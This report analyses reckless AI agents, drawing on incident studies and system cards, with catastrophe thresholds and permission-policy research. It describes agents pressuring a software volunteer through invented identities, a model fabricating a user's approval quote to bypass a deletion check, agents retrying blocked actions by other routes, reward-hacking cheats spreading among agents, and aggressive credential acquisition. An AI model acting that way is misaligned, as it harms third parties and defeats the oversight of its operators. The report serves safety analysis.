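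Anthropic also measured how often models cheated successfully during training on a large set of coding tasks. The rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, the newest. Cheating is different from destructive action, but this comparison covers several generations of models on similar tasks.

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers real internet use by seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

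In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

These rates also need careful interpretation because some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents overstepped in some correctly configured runs too. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting people or misusing the internet. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. Nine runs with overstepping may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions.

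### Why these figures can't isolate capability

Test conditions affect how often an agent exceeds its instructions at least as much as the choice of model does. Mythos 5.1's rate is 0%, 33% or 100% depending on the test, and below 0.01% in Anthropic's monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 3% of AISI's runs, about 15% of its AuthorizationBench runs and 48% of cases in OpenAI's own test. Comparing two models' rates is therefore almost meaningless when the rates come from different tests.

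Comparing models within one test is better, but the models still differ in training as well as capability, as they did in the shutdown tests. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed training environments explains much of the difference between its models in the sandbox test, and believes that removing those environments helped the newer models. If so, much of the improvement came from changes in training rather than from greater capability. The published rates don't show whether Mythos 5.1's greater skill helped it understand where the limits were, or whether it would have done even better with the same training and less skill.

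Even a single training run mixes gains in capability with training for better behaviour. Anthropic scored Opus 5 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, its average fell from about 4.4 early on to about 1.7 near the end. The model was presumably becoming more capable over that period, but Anthropic was also training it to behave better.

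The most informative comparisons change only one thing, and they suggest that training affects how often agents exceed their instructions more than capability does. In AuthorizationBench, extra reasoning with the same training made almost no difference. In the simulated Hugging Face attack, training the same model differently made a large difference. Two comparisons on different tasks are weak evidence, and neither tested a large gain in capability.

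### Fewer incidents can do more harm

Expected harm per task is the chance that an agent exceeds its instructions multiplied by the average harm when it does. A falling rate therefore lowers expected harm unless the average harm per incident grows at least as fast.

Suppose an office agent oversteps in 20% of its tasks and does $100 of damage each time, so the expected harm is $20 a task. Its replacement oversteps in only 10% of tasks, so the company trusts it with ten times as much authority, and each incident now does $1,000 of damage. The expected harm rises fivefold to $100 a task, but a manager who counted only incidents would see an improvement because there are half as many.

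To keep expected harm at $20, the rate would have to fall to 2%. By the same arithmetic, increasing authority about two and a half times would cancel the improvement from 82% to 33% in the hacking exercise. The worst case grows with authority no matter how far the rate falls.

This calculation makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that harm grows in proportion to authority, but an agent with access to ten databases may still damage only one. The second is that agents are no more careful when more is at stake. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 91 pairs of tasks. Overstepping would directly cause harm, such as losing money or exposing private information, in only one task of each pair. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the agents were more careful in the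 harmful versions, the difference was far too small to offset a tenfold increase in harm.

*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Its misaligned actions were rarer, but they could do more harm because the model was more capable.

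### What permission limits can do, and what they cost

Training mainly reduces how often an agent oversteps, while limits on its permissions reduce what it can do when it oversteps. In the office example, returning to the old level of authority would cut the new agent's expected harm from $100 to $10 a task. An August 2026 study examined how well ordinary users choose these limits.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

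One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that exceeded the agent's instructions. People in the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

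| Design | Average requests for permission | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model reviews actions first | 10 | 54% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection, though only the difference from the first group remained reliable after statistical correction. Their protection was weakest mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

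Yan can't say why participants approved so many requests. People who had set a category to "never" did not see requests in it, so those who did answer them may have been more permissive. The setting was also artificial, with no real money or messages at risk. Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar without them. Still, the study shows that asking the user is a weaker safeguard than the obedient simulated user in AuthorizationBench might suggest.

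A "never" rule works more like an end-stop, but it can block useful work. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven unrequested actions, but also six of the 11 necessary ones. The 16 "never" rules that people actually wrote blocked 31 unrequested actions and 11 necessary ones.

How much requested work a "never" setting blocks depends on how well the category separates necessary actions from unnecessary ones. None of the user's requests required private information, so "never" in that category would have blocked two unrequested actions and no requested ones. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, perhaps because they couldn't know in advance what the day would involve. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient or the amount. A user could let an assistant message one colleague freely but require approval for anyone new.

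Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools into categories. Given a rule to block a whole category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be the only barrier.

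Capable agents may also look for ways around a check. Anthropic's coding product has an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions, which Anthropic tested on records of the company's incidents. The reviewer would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic continued the run from a refusal, the model often tried something similar by another route, but its variations were simple and Anthropic expects the reviewer would broadly have stopped it. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a refusal. The reviewer would have refused only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise.

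Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, got past one check by inventing the user's consent. It was trying to delete a computing job to free capacity for an experiment. The deletion required the user's explicit approval, so the model made up a quotation in which the user asked it to bypass the limit. Such a check would be much harder to get past if it took the approval directly from the user instead of relying on the agent's report.

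## What a reckless agent would need to cause a catastrophe

The agents that went too far in 2026 deleted a database, took credentials and invented permission, but none caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means lasting harm on the scale of a trillion dollars, or very many deaths. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some of the disagreement about reckless agents comes from people using different thresholds.

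### Three conditions

For an agent of capability q, the damage bound is H(U(q), T(q)). U(q) includes any access the agent could acquire as it works, and T(q) is the time until someone stops it. Let C be the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe after people have repaired whatever they can. A catastrophe is possible only if

H(U(q), T(q)) ≥ C

Let τ be the shortest time in which the agent could set that much lasting harm in motion, including the time to gain access. If it could not cause that much harm, τ is infinite. The inequality then splits into two conditions, authority and timing. A third condition, persistence, is needed because the bound covers what an agent could do, and an agent that gives up early does much less than it could.

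- **Authority:** τ is finite, so some sequence of actions within the agent's reach leads to a catastrophe.
- **Timing:** τ is no longer than T, so the irreversible harm is under way before correction arrives.
- **Persistence:** the agent carries on through the ordinary obstacles and warnings along the way, such as refused logins, error messages and signs that a system is real.

When an agent faces many obstacles, small differences in persistence greatly change its chance of getting past them all. With 20 obstacles, an agent that carries on past each one 99% of the time has an 82% chance. At 90% the chance is 12%, and at 50% it is about one in a million.

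An agent must meet all three conditions to cause a catastrophe, but meeting them does not make one likely, because the agent's task may never lead it towards the dangerous actions.

A reckless agent does not need to want power to cause a catastrophe. People can give it authority, or it can acquire authority to finish a job. Whether people can intervene in time depends on how fast the harm happens and how fast they respond. A strong wish to finish the job is enough to make the agent persist, and so is a rule that cannot take warnings into account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that dangerous behaviour does not require malevolence and that a capable AI need not seek power. It suggests asking what people could still preserve or recover after the harm.

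A reckless agent doesn't need monstrous values to cause a catastrophe either. The argument for catastrophe that Thorstad examines relies on "catastrophic underweighting", in which agents care far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment. But a reckless agent could care about people and still fail to predict how its actions will affect them.

### Automated military decisions

Suppose a government expects an enemy attack to leave only minutes to respond, so it lets an AI agent order counter-strikes without human approval. The agent's task is to protect the country's forces. The agent then interprets an ambiguous sensor signal as an attack.

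All of the agent's authority is delegated, so it doesn't need to break into anything. The timing condition is also easy to meet, because nobody can undo the deaths from a strike. The agent needs very little persistence, since the government removed most of the obstacles to save time. Even a fixed rule could cause this catastrophe. A more capable agent might be better at recognising a false alarm, as Petrov did, which would make the catastrophe less likely but no smaller.

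The danger grows if the other side has also automated its decisions. Suppose the two systems take turns responding, with one response every minute, and each response uses 1.5 times the force of the last. After 15 minutes, the force is about 440 times what it was at the start. If people had to discuss each response for an hour first, neither side would have responded by then.

If a person must approve the strike, the agent cannot carry it out alone. But the person needs enough time and some independent information, or the approval becomes a formality.

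### An agent that reaches critical infrastructure

Suppose a factory asks an agent to cut its electricity costs. While looking for savings, the agent finds a contractor's credentials, which give it access to a regional power company's systems. It starts changing settings there because this seems to lower the factory's bill.

In this case the agent acquires its authority, and every condition for a catastrophe is harder to meet. The credentials it obtains may open only office systems, while the equipment that could do lasting damage is on a separate network. A blackout that ends the same evening is expensive but usually recoverable, so a catastrophe would probably require damage across a wide area that takes months to repair. The agent would also have to ignore many signs that it had strayed from its task.

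Suppose the agent needs 40 hours to gain enough access and one more to do the damage, so τ is 41 hours. A company that notices intruders within a day prevents the catastrophe, but one that takes two days is too late. A more capable agent might need only 15 hours to gain access, in which case noticing after a day would also be too late. Greater capability may also delay the response. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, more capable models choose complex methods that are harder for people to oversee casually.

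The 2026 incidents showed plenty of persistence and some growth in authority. People could repair most of the known harm, but that may not last. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, points out that severity depends on the tasks and resources people entrust to agents as well as on the agents' tendencies. It calls the move from code and data to infrastructure, finance and physical processes a key threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, as reposted by Webull, Anthropic still rated catastrophic harm from its models' known misbehaviour as unlikely, though it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

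Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar example, in which a coding agent maintains the software that manages an energy grid. They argue that an agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because getting even one change accepted would take considerable skill.

The paper's formal model compares performance with two baselines. The first is the result of acting with no information about the world or what the designers want, which the paper describes as useless but benign. The second is the result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective, which is typically much worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will tend to fall below that threshold.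 Writing an objective good enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from competence. This seems right for the grid, where an agent needs skill to get past the obstacles, but not for every system. The gas regulators in Massachusetts already had dangerous authority and needed no skill to use it. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' model also knows its environment and chooses the best possible plan for its objective. A reckless agent that mistakes a real company for an exercise is very different, so the theorem is little help in predicting how soon such an agent could meet the three conditions.

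### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Carlsmith's 2021 report focuses on systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A strategically aware system understands what it could gain from power over people and the world, and uses that understanding in its plans. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides the prerequisites for power-seeking into three groups:

- **Agency:** the system's plans drive its behaviour, it sticks to them well enough to carry them out, and the plans it considers include ones for taking power.
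- **Motivation:** it cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives:** taking power looks better to it than its best alternative, all things considered.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money (A), how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it (I), how much she fears failing (F), and how satisfied she is with her present life (S). Carlsmith gives no formula, but if her chance of success is p, a rough version is that she steals when

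p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

With A = 100, I = 30, F = 60 and S = 20, she steals if her chance of success is above about 62%. If success is certain, her fear of failure no longer matters. If she also has many ways to take the money, she can choose one that hardly troubles her conscience. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover works best for a system that is similarly placed, so far ahead that it could take over easily and by many routes, and finds it less clear that the incentives would favour taking power for weaker systems.

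A reckless agent can meet much of this list. The long period is the requirement it most often lacks. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into more computing power, even if it would help. The table compares a reckless agent with a fixed loop and with a power-seeking agent that meets all of Carlsmith's prerequisites.

| | Fixed loop | Reckless agent | Power-seeking agent |
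|---|---|---|---|
| What sets its authority | What people connected it to | What people gave it, plus what it acquires for the task | The same, plus whatever it expects to be useful later |
| Response to correction | Keeps firing until someone cuts it off | May work around it while the task is unfinished | Plans ahead to prevent it, if resisting looks worthwhile |
| Whether it hides | No | Sometimes, to look successful or avoid interruption | Yes, for as long as hiding protects its position |
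| When it stops | When its power, means or triggering signal runs out | When it finishes, gives up or runs out of time | Possibly never, since power stays useful |
| Whether people can recover | Yes, if the harm is reversible | Yes, if the harm is reversible and they can find what it changed | Only if they can also overcome its opposition |

Hiding is a poor way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models seek to appear successful, mostly because of a jumble of motivations that worked in training rather than coherent misaligned goals. Such an agent might hide a mistake to get a better score. The last row distinguishes the two more clearly, because a reckless agent has no reason to resist the repairs once its task is over.

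### Whether planning makes the danger distinctive

Carlsmith regards that opposition as the distinctive danger. Without it, Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it became existential. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% and raised it to over 10% a year later, but neither estimate covers reckless AI that doesn't seek power.

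The argument is strong for existential catastrophe, because permanent control over humanity would require someone or something to keep defeating every attempt at recovery, and a reckless agent that has finished its task has no reason to do so. It is weaker for a catastrophe of the size considered here, because people need time to notice and contain a problem. In the military example, the irreversible harm could happen before they do.

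Another objection to Carlsmith is that people can supply the planning and strategic awareness. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, carried out a detailed plan made by the people behind it. With a far more capable AI system, a person or government could choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and leave the system to carry out each step. Catastrophe might then come earlier than Carlsmith's argument suggests, because the system would need capability but not its own agentic planning or strategic awareness.

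Such a partnership could meet all three conditions if the person provided the authority, kept the operation hidden, and restarted the system whenever it stopped. Together, the person and the system would have all of Carlsmith's properties, and preventing the catastrophe would then depend partly on policing people. People who direct AI systems have to communicate with them and can supervise only a limited number at once, so investigators have more to look for.

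This argument is mostly about misuse, but it also shows that in cases of recklessness, the persistence can come from outside the agent. An impatient manager who restarts a job after every refusal, and gives the agent wider access each time, could supply both persistence and authority without meaning any harm.

### Limiting power instead of capability

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capability to keep increasing indefinitely, but they would prevent capable systems from gaining too much power. They reject the view that capability inevitably brings power and that safety therefore depends on giving powerful systems the right goals.

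Many of their proposals match the three conditions. Least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs, limits authority. Circuit breakers and monitoring shorten the time to correction, and reversible actions reduce the harm that remains afterwards. They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, since the person may start approving actions without checking them. Yan's findings support this concern, as participants personally approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead under their own rules.

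Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. One reason is that organisations will test a system on less critical work before trusting it with consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

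This is a good argument about delegated authority, although small tests can mislead. Yue's email agent had worked well on a test inbox before it started deleting her real one. The argument is much weaker for acquired authority, because nobody decides to grant it. In a later restatement, AI as Normal Technology describes a long causal chain between AI capability and social impact, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

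Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, the example with the clearest route to catastrophe, from their argument. They also accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, though they see that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the possible accident. Their approach still seems the most practical way to deal with a reckless agent, because each limit they propose works regardless of the agent's goals. But a capable agent may find a gap in a limit that its operators believe is sound.

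### Millions of agents at once

Companies are now giving many people the same kind of agent. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* says Muse can connect to email, payments, health apps and smart homes. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

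The total damage could therefore be large even if each agent can do little. If a shared fault made every account lose $500, the total would be $5 billion. A trillion-dollar loss would require every account to lose $100,000, so ordinary payments alone probably could not meet the authority condition. A fault that spread through email or disrupted other services might do more damage.

These agents also vary in how much authority they actually have. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that people choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and can disconnect a service at any time. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that Muse is designed to ask before taking more sensitive actions. If Meta can also switch off every copy centrally, it could stop a fault they all share with one decision, provided somebody notices the fault in time.

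Obstacles also protect less well when there are many agents. If ten million agents each faced 20 obstacles, with an independent 50% chance of continuing at each one, about ten would get past all 20. If the agents all reasoned the same way, nearly all of them might stop or nearly all might continue.

Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

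When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop the copying, because the record still showed agents a method that worked. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated.

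Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final rate to 12%. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted".

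These results suggest that an agent that would have stopped at a rule may persist because another agent has already broken it. But cheating on a faulty test is far less serious than causing a catastrophe, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

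A less controlled case at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how false mathematical proofs spread through the agents' shared library. About 24% of the agents objected, according to tbreak, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. They had noticed the problem early, but noticing a problem early speeds up correction only if whoever notices it can act on it.

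### When a long task looks like power-seeking

A reckless agent with one short job has no use for a password once the job is done, but one with a long job may need it again. Suppose a company asks an agent to help it grow over five years, and the work involves 1,000 smaller jobs. If each job has a 1% chance of needing a particular password, the agent can expect to use it ten times, so it has a good reason to keep it. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and influence over staff.

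This is power-seeking by the definition used so far, because the agent is keeping resources for a wide range of later aims, though all of those aims come from the task it was given. Its incentive to avoid interruption would end with the task, but it would last for most of the five years. An operator watching in the second year might be unable to tell this agent from one that sought power for its own purposes.

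Some of this behaviour already occurs on a small scale. NDTV quotes a February 2026 Anthropic report that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal use. These tokens are digital keys that let a program act on someone's behalf. The quotation does not show whether the model acquired them for one job or for later ones.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that groups of agents would tend to be more ambitious than a typical agent, because agents with ambitious goals get stuck more often and need more resources, which makes them more likely to recruit others. Anderson admits that the attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for this, since its agents teamed up after getting stuck but kept to a modest aim.

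One precaution is to divide a long job into short ones and withdraw the agent's access after each. In the five-year example, the agent would have to ask for the password about ten times, which is a small inconvenience. Carlsmith expects people can get a large amount of useful work from systems that care only about short periods. Dividing the work would not suit every job, since some depend on plans that take years to produce results. Even then, the company could let the agent keep its notes while withdrawing its access.
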